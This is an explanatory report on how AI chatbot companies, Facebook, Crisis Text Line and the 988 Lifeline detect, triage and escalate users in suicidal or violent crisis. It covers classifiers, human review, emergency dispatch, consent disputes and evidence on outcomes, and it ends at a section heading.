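# How AI companies handle users in crisis: detection, human review and outside help

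## What a crisis escalation is and what capacity means

People tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini things they have told nobody else, and occasionally a user's message suggests they may soon kill themselves or attack someone. Crisis escalation means passing such a case from automated handling to a person or service able to act on the risk. The case may go to an employee who reads the conversation, the user's parent, the police, or a crisis line, which is a telephone, text or chat service where trained people help those in acute distress. Within the company, the trust and safety department, which enforces the rules and handles harm to users, usually does this work.

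Search engines have shown crisis hotline numbers for more than a decade. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that chatbots differ because people return to them before, during and after a crisis. It also says that chatbots are exposed to suicidal thoughts on a scale that no clinician matches.

### One case from message to follow-up

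Daniel is an imaginary 34-year-old user. Most of the stages he passes through come from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced an alert service for adults.

Late on a Thursday, Daniel tells a chatbot that he does not intend to be alive on Sunday and asks for help with a letter to his sister. A classifier, a model that scores text for a category such as suicidal intent, gives the message a high score. The system attaches a flag, an automated mark that the conversation may show a risk of serious harm. Meanwhile, the chatbot replies with sympathy and displays a crisis line number. Daniel named his sister as his trusted contact some months ago, so he also sees a notice that OpenAI may alert her, with a few words he could use to write to her first.

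Daniel's flag joins a queue. Triage means sorting that queue by urgency so that reviewers reach the most dangerous cases first, and Daniel's deadline puts him near the top. A trained person then reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do. OpenAI aims to complete this human review in under an hour. The reviewer needs the context because the flagged message could be a song lyric or a scene from a novel. After finding two weeks of messages about debt and sleeplessness, the reviewer decides that the concern is serious. Daniel's sister then receives a short notice that says self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks her to check on him. The notice doesn't quote his messages.

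After that, much depends on the sister. OpenAI's announcement describes no later step, such as asking her whether she reached him. Crisis lines treat follow-up as part of the job. At 988, the national crisis line in the United States, counsellors offer further contact as the conversation ends. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* also calls for a supervisor to review every dispatch of emergency services with the staff involved, to see whether something less invasive would have kept the person safe.

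Had Daniel named nobody, OpenAI's published steps would have left him with the crisis-line number and the chatbot's encouragement to use it.

### How a case reaches the company

Daniel's case began with automated detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools as classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and software that matches files against known ones. The company adds that some risks show only in a pattern across one long conversation or several, where each message looks harmless by itself. Automated detection reaches people who would never ask for help, but it gives the reviewer little beyond text and account history.

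A case can also arrive through customer support, when a user asks for help or a mother writes that her son's chats frighten her. She may know things a classifier can't detect, such as an earlier suicide attempt or where he is tonight. But staff have to match her report to an account and judge whether it is true. When someone calls about another person, 988 Lifeline advises counsellors to collect everything the caller knows about the risk, contact details for both people, and the relationship between them. It supports keeping the caller anonymous only where naming them could add to the danger or where their identity matters less than the report. The counsellor may then bring the person at risk into a three-way call. A company's support desk would need much the same information before it could help.

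Police requests run in the opposite direction, with an officer who already believes someone is in danger asking the company for data. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company releases data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious physical injury. The second kind of release, which doesn't require a court order, is called an emergency disclosure. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026.

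### The possible actions, from least to most intrusive

The mildest action is a supportive reply, in which the chatbot continues the conversation, acknowledges the user's distress and encourages them to talk to someone. No outsider learns about the conversation.

The next response is a referral, in which the company gives the user contact details for a service, such as a crisis-line number, and leaves the user to make contact. Clinicians distinguish this from a warm handoff, in which the helper connects the person directly to the next helper and stays until they have made contact. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. That study took place in a paediatric clinic with mental health services on the same site, which a chatbot doesn't have. As of winter 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz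 knew of no AI company that connected users in a suicidal crisis directly to human support. They also doubt that it helps for a chatbot to show a number and end the conversation, because a person in crisis may feel abandoned.

A safety notification is a short alert to someone in the user's own life. Adults choose this contact in advance. For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent who has linked their account to the teenager's.

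A ban closes the account. OpenAI bans people who use its tools to plan violence, and users can appeal. Banning someone doesn't involve telling anyone outside the company, so it is arguably less intrusive than a notification. But a ban is a punishment, and afterward the company can no longer see what the person does.

A law enforcement referral is the company's own decision to report a user to police. Active rescue goes further and sends emergency services to a person at imminent risk, with or without consent. The term comes from crisis hotlines. The American network's older policy, *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016), paired it with "active engagement", the effort to win the caller's cooperation. The network has since replaced the term with voluntary and involuntary "emergency service intervention". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director,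 told Mad in America, a publication critical of conventional psychiatry, that the revised policy was "not that different" in practice. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) allows involuntary intervention only as a last resort, after counsellors have tried to calm the situation and agree on something milder, and only if the person cannot or will not act to stay safe, or an attempt has already begun.

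### Why risk to oneself and risk to others follow different rules

Under the policy in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), conversations in which a user plans to harm others go to a small team that can ban the account and may tell the police if the threat is imminent and serious. OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. Crisis lines do not separate self-harm from harm to others in this way. 988 Lifeline (2024) expects counsellors to call emergency services when harm "to self or others" is imminent or in progress and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan.

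The argument for OpenAI's division starts from how police involvement affects suicidal people. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many of them hide their thoughts to avoid involuntary hospitalisation, and a visit from armed officers is itself a danger to members of some minorities. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) goes further and calls for an end to all interventions without consent. If users learn that disclosing suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may bring police to their door, some will stop disclosing them, and the chatbot will be unable to direct them to help.

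The case for outside help is stronger when a user threatens someone else, because the potential victim is not in the conversation. A sympathetic reply and a crisis-line number protect that victim only if the person making the threat responds to them. OpenAI's threshold for telling the police is correspondingly flexible, and it does not require a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack before it treats the risk as imminent and credible.

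Under this division, an adult who is in immediate danger and has named no trusted contact gets no outside intervention from the company, whereas a 988 counsellor who knew the same facts might send an ambulance. The division also works poorly for people who intend to kill someone else and then themselves.

### Measuring capacity

A company has enough capacity if real cases reach someone who can act while action still helps. The workload depends on how many cases arrive per hour and what share of them the automated system sends to a person. How much of that work the team can handle depends on the number of reviewers on shift and the minutes they spend on each case. If cases come in faster than reviewers can read them, the queue grows, and this can happen during a night-time peak even when the daily average looks manageable. Reviewers' languages also matter, since a team that reads only English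 cannot judge a flag in Tagalog, however short its queue is. Together, these factors determine the time from message to action, which is the only one of these measures that the person in danger experiences directly.

Content moderators already work with such measures. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* describes "review time", the time a moderator takes to decide on one item, as a basis for forecasting how much moderation a platform will need.

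The workload also depends on how accurate the flags are. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real cases. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces precision. The system catches more people in danger, but it also flags more fiction and song lyrics, so the people in danger wait longer for review.

One working system illustrates nearly all of these quantities. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for messages that patients sent to an American online mental-health provider. A list of crisis phrases filtered the messages, and a statistical model scored those that passed. In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, roughly 138 an hour, and the phrase list let 9,795 through. The error rates imply that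 the model then raised about 780 alerts over the month, or about one an hour. Each went to crisis specialists in the workplace chat program Slack. Sensitivity was 97.5% and precision 66%, so about one alert in three was false. The daily median time from message to specialist was between 8 and 13 minutes, compared with an average of over nine hours before the system was introduced. Almost all of the 8 to 13 minutes passed before the alert appeared. Specialists typically picked it up within a minute, which was feasible at one alert an hour.

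These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because most of the month's messages were easy to dismiss, such as thanks for arranging an appointment. On an earlier test set, which included the messages patients had sent in the week before a known crisis, the same model wrongly flagged 88% of the messages that were not crises, and precision fell to 35%. Chatbot conversations contain plenty of sad, dark or fictional writing that would be just as hard to sort. The phrase list also missed some people, including one who wrote of being "tired of being alive". Swaminathan and colleagues measured how fast staff saw a message but did not establish whether patients fared better as a result.

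Sorting also makes some people wait longer so that others wait less. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* found that automated triage on a peer-support forum cut the median wait for a moderator's reply to a crisis message from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes, and that training the moderators cut it further to 29 minutes. Over the training period, the wait for the least urgent messages rose from 22 to 33 minutes. That increase seems acceptable, provided the sorting is accurate.

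Large platforms publish little of this. In 2019, independent experts whom Facebook had commissioned to assess its transparency reports asked it to release precision and recall (another word for sensitivity). Facebook gave a non-committal answer, although it already used such measures internally, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Companies that do report speed may measure it in days. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, which covers reports from outside organisations, gives the share of cases resolved within five days. OpenAI's goal for trusted contacts is much shorter, at one hour, but it is a goal, not a reported result, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who cannot keep up.

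### Why clinicians predict suicide poorly

Even trained clinicians in the room with a patient cannot reliably tell who will attempt suicide, and more reviewers and better classifiers would not remove that difficulty. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. They name past behaviour (earlier attempts and self-harm) as the strongest predictor, and note that most AI systems have no access to that history.

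Even the strongest predictor is weak. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes two meta-analyses. In the first, clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who harmed themselves after leaving hospital as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high risk did not harm themselves. Their ratings were slightly better than chance. In the second, which combined several risk factors, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide over about five years, against 0.9% of the rest. The high-risk group was in more danger, but about 95% of its members did not die by suicide in that time.

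The main reason is that suicide is rare, so a warning sign can multiply a person's risk many times and still leave it low. In a study of more than 80,000 people, those who thought about death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who never had such thoughts, but their risk over four years was still only 0.3%.

Prediction is even harder over shorter periods, and a reviewer wants to know whether someone is in danger tonight. If someone dies three months after a warning about this week, that warning counts as a false alarm. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. They estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. Most chatbot users are at much lower risk than these patients.

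Suicide is also hard to predict because between 50% and 60% of suicidal people tell nobody about their suicidal thoughts. The intensity of these thoughts can change within hours, and 11% to 17% of people who attempted suicide report no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. Computer models have not solved these problems. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 computer models that classified people accurately overall, but their accuracy in predicting an actual suicide was "near zero". Both results are possible because suicide is so rare that a model predicting no suicides at all would be right about nearly everyone.

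None of this contradicts the telehealth detector's 97.5% sensitivity, because Swaminathan's team checked whether a message described a crisis, which a specialist can judge by reading it, and did not try to forecast who would die. Some clinicians now want risk assessment to focus on the patient's present state instead of prediction. Under the English guideline on self-harm, staff should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. One alternative that Teismann and colleagues discuss is to describe what is already present, such as how intense the thoughts are, whether there is a plan and how close the person is to acting, and to respond because the harm is plausible and grave, without claiming to know its probability. A reviewer can do this by reading Daniel's conversation.

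## Before chatbots: what social networks and crisis lines built, 2011 to 2022

Social networks and crisis lines had built crisis escalation systems before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Facebook searched its members' posts for signs of suicidal intent and sometimes called the police. Crisis lines sorted people by urgency, talked with them, and sent emergency services when talking was not enough. Most of the available evidence on how often such systems act and whether people are safer afterwards comes from both groups' records.

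### How Facebook's system worked

Facebook at first relied on users to notice when a friend was at risk. In 2011 it partnered with the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the US phone network now called 988, and let users report a friend's worrying post. The friend then received an email encouraging them to call the Lifeline or chat with a crisis worker, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* (2019). Facebook extended the tool in June 2016. A team would review each reported post and suggest what to say to the person at risk, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Facebook offers tools for those who fear a friend may be suicidal*.

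Friends often reported posts too late or not at all. The problem became more obvious after Facebook introduced live video in 2016 and dozens of users broadcast suicide attempts. In 2017 the company added a classifier that searched posts and videos without waiting for a report.

Facebook's engineers started with a list of phrases that experts associated with suicide, but it kept catching people who complained that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. The company's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes the model that replaced the list. It cut each post into short runs of words and checked how often each run appeared in posts with and without suicidal thoughts. Runs more common in the suicidal posts received positive weights, the others received negative ones, and the model combined the weights into a score for the post. A second model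 scored the comments underneath. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, then combined both scores with facts such as the hour and the day of the week.

Friends' comments were very useful for assessing posts. "Are you OK?" suggested that friends took a post seriously. Friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" under the posts that reviewers judged most urgent, while "Call anytime" was more typical of milder cases. Facebook later added neural networks, including one trained only on comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person intervention.

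The engineers also had to find good training examples, because genuine suicidal posts were rare compared with ordinary ones. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), they used the many posts that friends had reported but trained reviewers had judged harmless, including the homework complaints. These were far more useful for training the model than random posts about holidays.

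Friends' reports and the classifier's flags went through the same human review. Software ranked the queue so that reviewers saw the most worrying cases first. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, wrote that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Facebook then employed thousands of content reviewers, including a group trained to handle suicide and self-harm cases. When reviewers opened a video, the software showed them the points where viewers had commented or reported most.

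Usually the most a reviewer did was have Facebook show the person helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger looked imminent, a smaller team with experience in police forces, suicide hotlines or social services reviewed the case again. The team could ask local first responders for a wellness check, a visit to see whether the person was safe. Software helped the team work out where the person was and which agency to call.

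Facebook also tried something close to a warm handoff. In 2017, the company was piloting a way for users to reach counsellors from Crisis Text Line and the Lifeline directly through Messenger, its chat service, according to Scientific American.

### What Facebook disclosed about results

In late 2017, during the first month of its expanded system, Facebook worked with first responders on more than 100 wellness checks that began with its own detection. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, put it at 3,500 over the past year, or about ten a day. None of these totals included checks that started with a friend's report.

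Ten checks a day is very few for a network of that size. Facebook had more than 1.65 billion members in 2016, so 3,500 checks a year come to about two per million members. Suicide kills roughly 100 people per million worldwide each year. Even allowing for the countries where the system did not run, Facebook called first responders in only a tiny share of the cases where someone was in danger. Nobody outside the company could judge whether that threshold was sensible, because Facebook did not say how many posts the classifier flagged, how many the reviewers dismissed or how many checks involved a real emergency.

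The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, published at the end of 2018, offers a few individual cases instead. Reporters obtained four police reports:

- In Rock Hill, South Carolina, Facebook gave police the latitude and longitude of a man who was broadcasting a suicide attempt. Two other callers had been unable to say where he was. Officers found him and took him to hospital.
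- In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called at 6:09 a.m., almost an hour after a neighbouring police department had raised the alarm. The man had already died.
- In Macon, Georgia, officers had reached a teenager before Facebook called. She survived.
- In Ohio, police found a woman who denied having suicidal thoughts. The officer told her that she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody.

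The late calls in Mashpee and Macon date from 2017, before Facebook announced its wider rollout, so they are weak evidence of how fast the mature system was. The Ohio case is harder to classify. The woman had written that she intended to kill herself when she got home, so Facebook's alarm was reasonable on the text alone, but it is unknown whether the forced evaluation helped her.

### Why the system did not run in the European Union

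By late 2018 the scoring system worked in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic worldwide, except in the European Union. The New York Times attributed the EU's exclusion to data protection laws that restrict the collection of personal details such as health information. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, generally requires explicit consent or a specific legal exception before a company may process health information. Facebook users could opt out only by no longer posting or by deleting their accounts.

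But the company told journalists in 2019 that detecting suicidal posts did not amount to collecting health data, because the software assessed a post and not a person's mental health. By that reasoning, the European rules on health data should have been much less of an obstacle.

### The critics and Facebook's reply

The legal scholar Mason Marks, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), contrasted Facebook's programme with hospital research. A hospital team predicting suicide from medical records needs approval from an ethics board and publishes its methods. Facebook did not have to get approval or publish its methods, although its predictions could send police to someone's home. Marks pointed to cases in which American officers had shot people in a mental health crisis, including Jason Harrison, whose mother had called Dallas police in 2014 for help getting him to hospital.

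His most damaging point is that Facebook trained its model on friends' reports and reviewers' decisions, whereas hospital researchers can check their predictions against later suicide attempts. Facebook's model may therefore have learned what friends and reviewers think a suicidal person sounds like. It would then repeat their mistakes, and the company's internal quality checks could not reveal them because those checks compared reviewers with the same standard.

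Outcome data would have helped, but Facebook had little. A spokeswoman told Marks that first responders usually kept the results of wellness checks confidential. The company told The New York Times that it did not track outcomes, for privacy reasons. Both explanations are partly convincing, but researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who ran a suicide prediction programme on veterans' medical records, were able to compare deaths among participants and non-participants.

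The psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett were mainly concerned about consent. In a 2019 opinion paper, they asked Facebook to follow the standards of clinical research, with outside review and informed consent from users. Torous doubted that the average user knew about the screening, and Marks worried that users who did know would keep quiet.

Davis replied that speed saves lives and that too much detail about the software would let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason to keep the trigger phrases secret, but it does not explain why Facebook withheld the share of wellness checks that found someone in danger, a number that would help nobody evade detection. James Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, rejected the comparison with medicine and called the demand for medical-style regulation misguided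 and alarmist. John Draper, who directed the Lifeline, praised Facebook as "way ahead of the pack", though the nonprofit that ran the Lifeline had received money from the company.

Philosophers have asked whether companies should look for users at risk of suicide. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, imagine a firm whose maintenance cameras happen to show a person about to attempt suicide. A passer-by who saw this would clearly have to help. The firm could help reliably only if it paid staff to watch and respond, which is more than most people would demand of a private business. They conclude that Facebook was not obliged to run its system and earned no special moral credit for doing so, but that companies can play an important part if they respect users' autonomy and public bodies set the conditions. Twitter had done less than Facebook,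 acting only on users' reports.

### How Crisis Text Line orders its queue

Facebook had to find people who had not asked it for help. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, had the easier task of deciding whom to answer first. When it opened in 2013, counsellors read the waiting messages and picked the person who seemed worst off. A list of 50 words, chosen mostly by instinct, was used to move some conversations to the top. The list flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal and missed people who described an attempt without using any of the words.

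*Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* (Wallace, 2016) describes the ranking algorithm that followed. When counsellors clicked a button, the system connected them to the texter whose opening messages it ranked as most urgent, instead of showing them the queue. Conversations it marked as severe were six times as likely as others to involve thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and nine times as likely to end with the counsellor calling emergency services.

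Average waits at Crisis Text Line fell by roughly 30%, because counsellors stopped spending time reading the queue. Triage on the peer-support forum described earlier had made the least urgent users wait longer. The same may have happened to some of Crisis Text Line's low-risk texters, since the 30% figure is an average.

The charity trained a later version of the model on the first few messages of past conversations, using the risk level that counsellors recorded afterwards. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, this version produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. The page also reports an accuracy of 90.2%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because most texters are not at imminent risk.

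Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the neural networks that came next identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the charity was able to answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The networks therefore did not prioritize about one in seven people at severe risk. They used only the opening messages, so they could not detect a plan that someone first mentioned half an hour later.

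Fast answers also depended on having enough people. Experience Magazine reported a target of 30 seconds for a personal reply to high-risk texters and five minutes for everyone, with 4,500 volunteers to meet it. Demand could jump without warning, as it did after the actor Robin Williams died by suicide, when many hotlines received two to four times their usual volume for days. Crisis Text Line built a forecasting system to call in volunteers early. During five surges in 2019, it answered 93% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

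### The Loris dispute

All this depended on an archive of tens of millions of messages from people in distress. The charity Crisis Text Line said in its *Data Philosophy* (2019) that it shared data "to support smarter research, policy, and community organizing". In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity also shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company it had spun off and partly owned, which sold customer service software.

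Crisis Text Line answered that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the arrangement. Critics doubted that a person who texts a hotline in a suicidal crisis can meaningfully agree to terms of service. They also objected to the purpose of the sharing, since people had written those messages to get help for themselves. Within days the charity stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete what it had.

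### The Lifeline's rule on acting without consent

The Lifeline, which became 988 in July 2022, is a network of more than 200 independent centres that follow one set of rules. Its policy on imminent risk grew out of evidence that counsellors were doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened to calls at 13 crisis centres in an earlier American network and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of these calls, eight callers changed their minds during the call, and in ten cases the counsellor started no rescue.

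In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police?* (2022), Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network, explains its reasons for intervening. It accepts that involuntary hospitalisation can do harm and that police are a questionable response to suicide risk. But it cites research that most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying, so someone who refuses help may later be glad of it. Trans Lifeline accuses 988 of having made rescue without consent systematic.

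The current *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) leaves counsellors less room for individual judgement than Facebook's reviewers had. Counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor completes a structured safety assessment. If the person has taken any action to harm themselves that day, the counsellor checks at once whether an attempt is in progress. A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open. When a centre sends emergency services, staff must confirm that the responders reached the person, and the supervisor's review should ideally follow within 72 hours. Facebook usually did not learn what happened after its call.

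### How often counsellors send emergency services

The Lifeline has long said that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to emergency services. Researchers have published much higher percentages, mainly because they counted different calls. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) compiles the main figures.

| Calls studied | Number | Share in which emergency services were sent or contacted |
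|---|---|---|
| Attempts in progress, 13 centres, 2003–04 | 33 | 18% |
| Callers at risk of suicide, study published in 2007 | 1,085 | 13% |
| All calls, four Lifeline centres, 2007 | 42,242 | 2.4% |
| Calls at imminent risk, eight Lifeline centres, 2012 | 491 | about 43% |
| All calls, centres that reported data, fiscal years 2020–23 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% |
| All calls, national backup centres, mid-2019 to 2023 | 1,155,584 | 1.7% |

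In the largest sample, counsellors recorded imminent risk in 66,209 calls, about 3% of the total. A quarter of these calls led to a dispatch with the caller's consent, and another quarter led to a dispatch without it. In a further 8%, responders went out but could not find the person, and the records do not show whether the caller had consented.

988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* tells users that over half of emergency dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's largest sample, that is true only when excluding people whom responders never found. Consent is recorded for 43% of all dispatches in the sample.

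Centres also varied widely around the average. In the 2007 sample, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Callers may have differed, but a seventeenfold gap suggests that counsellors also applied different standards. About 90 centres reported data while the network paid them extra to do so, but only 20 still did by late 2023. Vibrant told CBS News that it was working on a national standard for what centres must report.

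In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that it would lead to forced hospitalisation. These fears are out of proportion for callers who are not at imminent risk, because both outcomes are rare for them. Fear is more justified among callers at imminent risk, who have the most reason to call, because about one in four of their calls led to an unwanted dispatch.

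### Answer rates, staffing and money

In 2020 the Lifeline answered about 30% of its chats and 56% of its texts. By May 2024 it answered 88% of calls, 83% of chats and 97% of texts, according to Livingston's *In 2 years since the launch of 988, 10 million contacts* (2024). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Suicide Prevention* (2026) that the answer rate for calls rose between July 2022 and September 2025, while the rates for texts and chats fluctuated. Nextgov reported in *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) that average response times for texts and chats also varied widely in fiscal 2025.

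Local answer rates have also improved. Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026) shows that centres in the state answered 68% of its calls in July 2022 and 93% in June 2026. Calls that a local centre doesn't answer within two minutes go to a national backup centre, and unanswered texts and chats go there after five minutes. The backup centres work only in English, so users of the Spanish-language service have no backup and can wait indefinitely.

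Monthly calls to the 988 Lifeline rose by about 87% and texts by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025. Total volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year before and nearly 50% higher than two years before, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). But fewer than one in five people in crisis use the service, according to Wise's *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (2026).

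The network received about 460,000 calls in July 2025, and an average call lasts 14 minutes. To answer them all, about 144 counsellors would have to be on the phone at all times. This rough estimate leaves out the 213,000 texts and chats, night-time peaks, breaks, notes and the time counsellors spend waiting for the next call.

The federal agency in charge, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, awarded $635.7 million to Vibrant, the network's administrator, for 2021 to 2026 and another $505.7 million to states and territories for local capacity. States add their own money, some of it from telephone fees. Vibrant's next five-year contract is worth $255 million, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026), though the two contracts may not cover the same work. Specialised services have been easier to cut than the main line.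 A service for LGBTQ+ young people closed in July 2025, and in March 2026 the agency was still deciding how to spend the money Congress had since provided to restore it.

### Whether callers are better off

In 2007, Madelyn Gould and colleagues published the best-known study of suicidal callers. Counsellors at eight American centres assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the beginning and end of each call, and suicidality fell significantly in between. The researchers reached 380 of the callers again within a few weeks and found that hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have calmed down without the call, and those who agreed to a second interview may have been doing better than the 65% who did not take part. Even so, the counsellors measured a change within a single conversation, and Facebook never showed that much for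 its wellness checks.

Gould's later study covered 491 imminent-risk calls from 2012. In 192 of them (39%), the counsellor judged that the conversation had lowered the risk enough to make a rescue unnecessary. When an attempt was already in progress, counsellors judged that they had reduced the risk enough in only 10% of calls, and emergency services went out in 77%. The counsellors were assessing their own work, so they probably overstated how often they reduced the risk.

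Evidence on deaths is newer and less direct. *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), from PolicyLab, a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a study of people aged 15 to 34. After 988 opened, about 4,400 fewer of them died by suicide than expected from earlier trends, a difference of 11%. In the states that used 988 most, the difference was 18%. This pattern makes it more plausible that the line contributed, but states with busy crisis lines may also have better mental health care. PolicyLab acknowledges that the data cannot prove that 988 caused the difference.

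### What carries over to chatbot conversations

A chatbot company can copy many of these methods without a social network or a telephone line. It can rank its queue as Crisis Text Line did and review every serious decision afterwards, as 988 does. It can also train its classifier on the flags that reviewers reject, which was Facebook's most useful discovery.

Chatbots lack many of the safeguards social networks had, and the most important is a user's friends. Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal of risk, and a private conversation with a chatbot has neither. Nobody sees Daniel's message and writes "Tell me where you are" underneath. A relative can contact the company only if Daniel has told them about the chats or they have seen his screen. This privacy also makes the consent problem worse, since people who post on Facebook at least expect others to read their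 posts.

A chatbot company has far more text to work with than Facebook or Crisis Text Line did. Facebook's model often assessed a single post, and Crisis Text Line's assessed a few opening messages. A chatbot user may have described a worsening situation over several weeks. The longer record gives a reviewer a better basis for a decision but takes more time to read.

Even crisis lines have trouble locating people. 988 routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by area code and chats by a zip code entered by the user. This is enough to choose a local centre but not to find an exact address. At the centres in Drapeau's largest sample, responders failed to find the person in about one dispatch in seven. A chatbot company may know only an email address and an IP address that indicates a city. Facebook's success in Rock Hill depended on the coordinates of the man's phone.

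The lack of a trained counsellor is harder to make up for. Saltz and Leibowicz describe gatekeepers, ordinary people who learn to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. One participant in their consultations suggested that chatbots might fill this role, and a chatbot could ask the questions that 988 requires. Later chatbots did begin to direct users to crisis lines. But the employee who reviews the conversation reads it afterwards and cannot ask the user anything. On a crisis line, the person who decides whether to send police has usually spent several minutes trying to avoid the need for them.

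## November 2022 to August 2025: moderation without a route to help

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the company already had classifiers that could recognise writing about self-harm. It had built them to decide whether a text was acceptable, and had no comparable way to find out whether the writer was safe. By the spring of 2025, some users had repeatedly told ChatGPT that they wanted to die, and others were trying to tell OpenAI that long conversations with the chatbot had harmed them. In the three cases with the fullest public record, no OpenAI employee seems to have recognised the danger in time to help.

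### What the classifiers were for

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published three months before the launch, described how OpenAI trained its moderation models. The team listed the kinds of text it wanted to detect, including sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. People followed written instructions to sort example passages into these categories, and the models learned from the sorted examples to score new text. Unwanted text is rare in ordinary traffic, so the team was short of examples, as Facebook's engineers had been. It therefore used active learning, in which a partly trained model selects the passages it would learn most from once a person has labelled them.

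Such a model scores only the text, not the situation of the person who wrote it. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, part of a lawsuit over their son's death, reproduces OpenAI's early guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour, which it dates to July 2022. The guidelines defined self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, and told the chatbot to refuse requests for it with a line such as "I can't answer that". A novelist's death scene fits that definition, but Daniel's remark that he does not intend to be alive on Sunday arguably doesn't. If the chatbot had applied the rule to him anyway, it would have refused to answer, and nobody else would have learned of his remark.

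OpenAI also had an investigations team, which looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2025 the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

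OpenAI had a way to report child abuse material outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company detects this material with a specialised classifier and with blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and reports any attempt to upload it. The same document lists promoting suicide among the banned uses, alongside scams. But a user who feels suicidal has broken no rule, so a department that enforces rules has little to offer them.

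### Labelling text in Kenya

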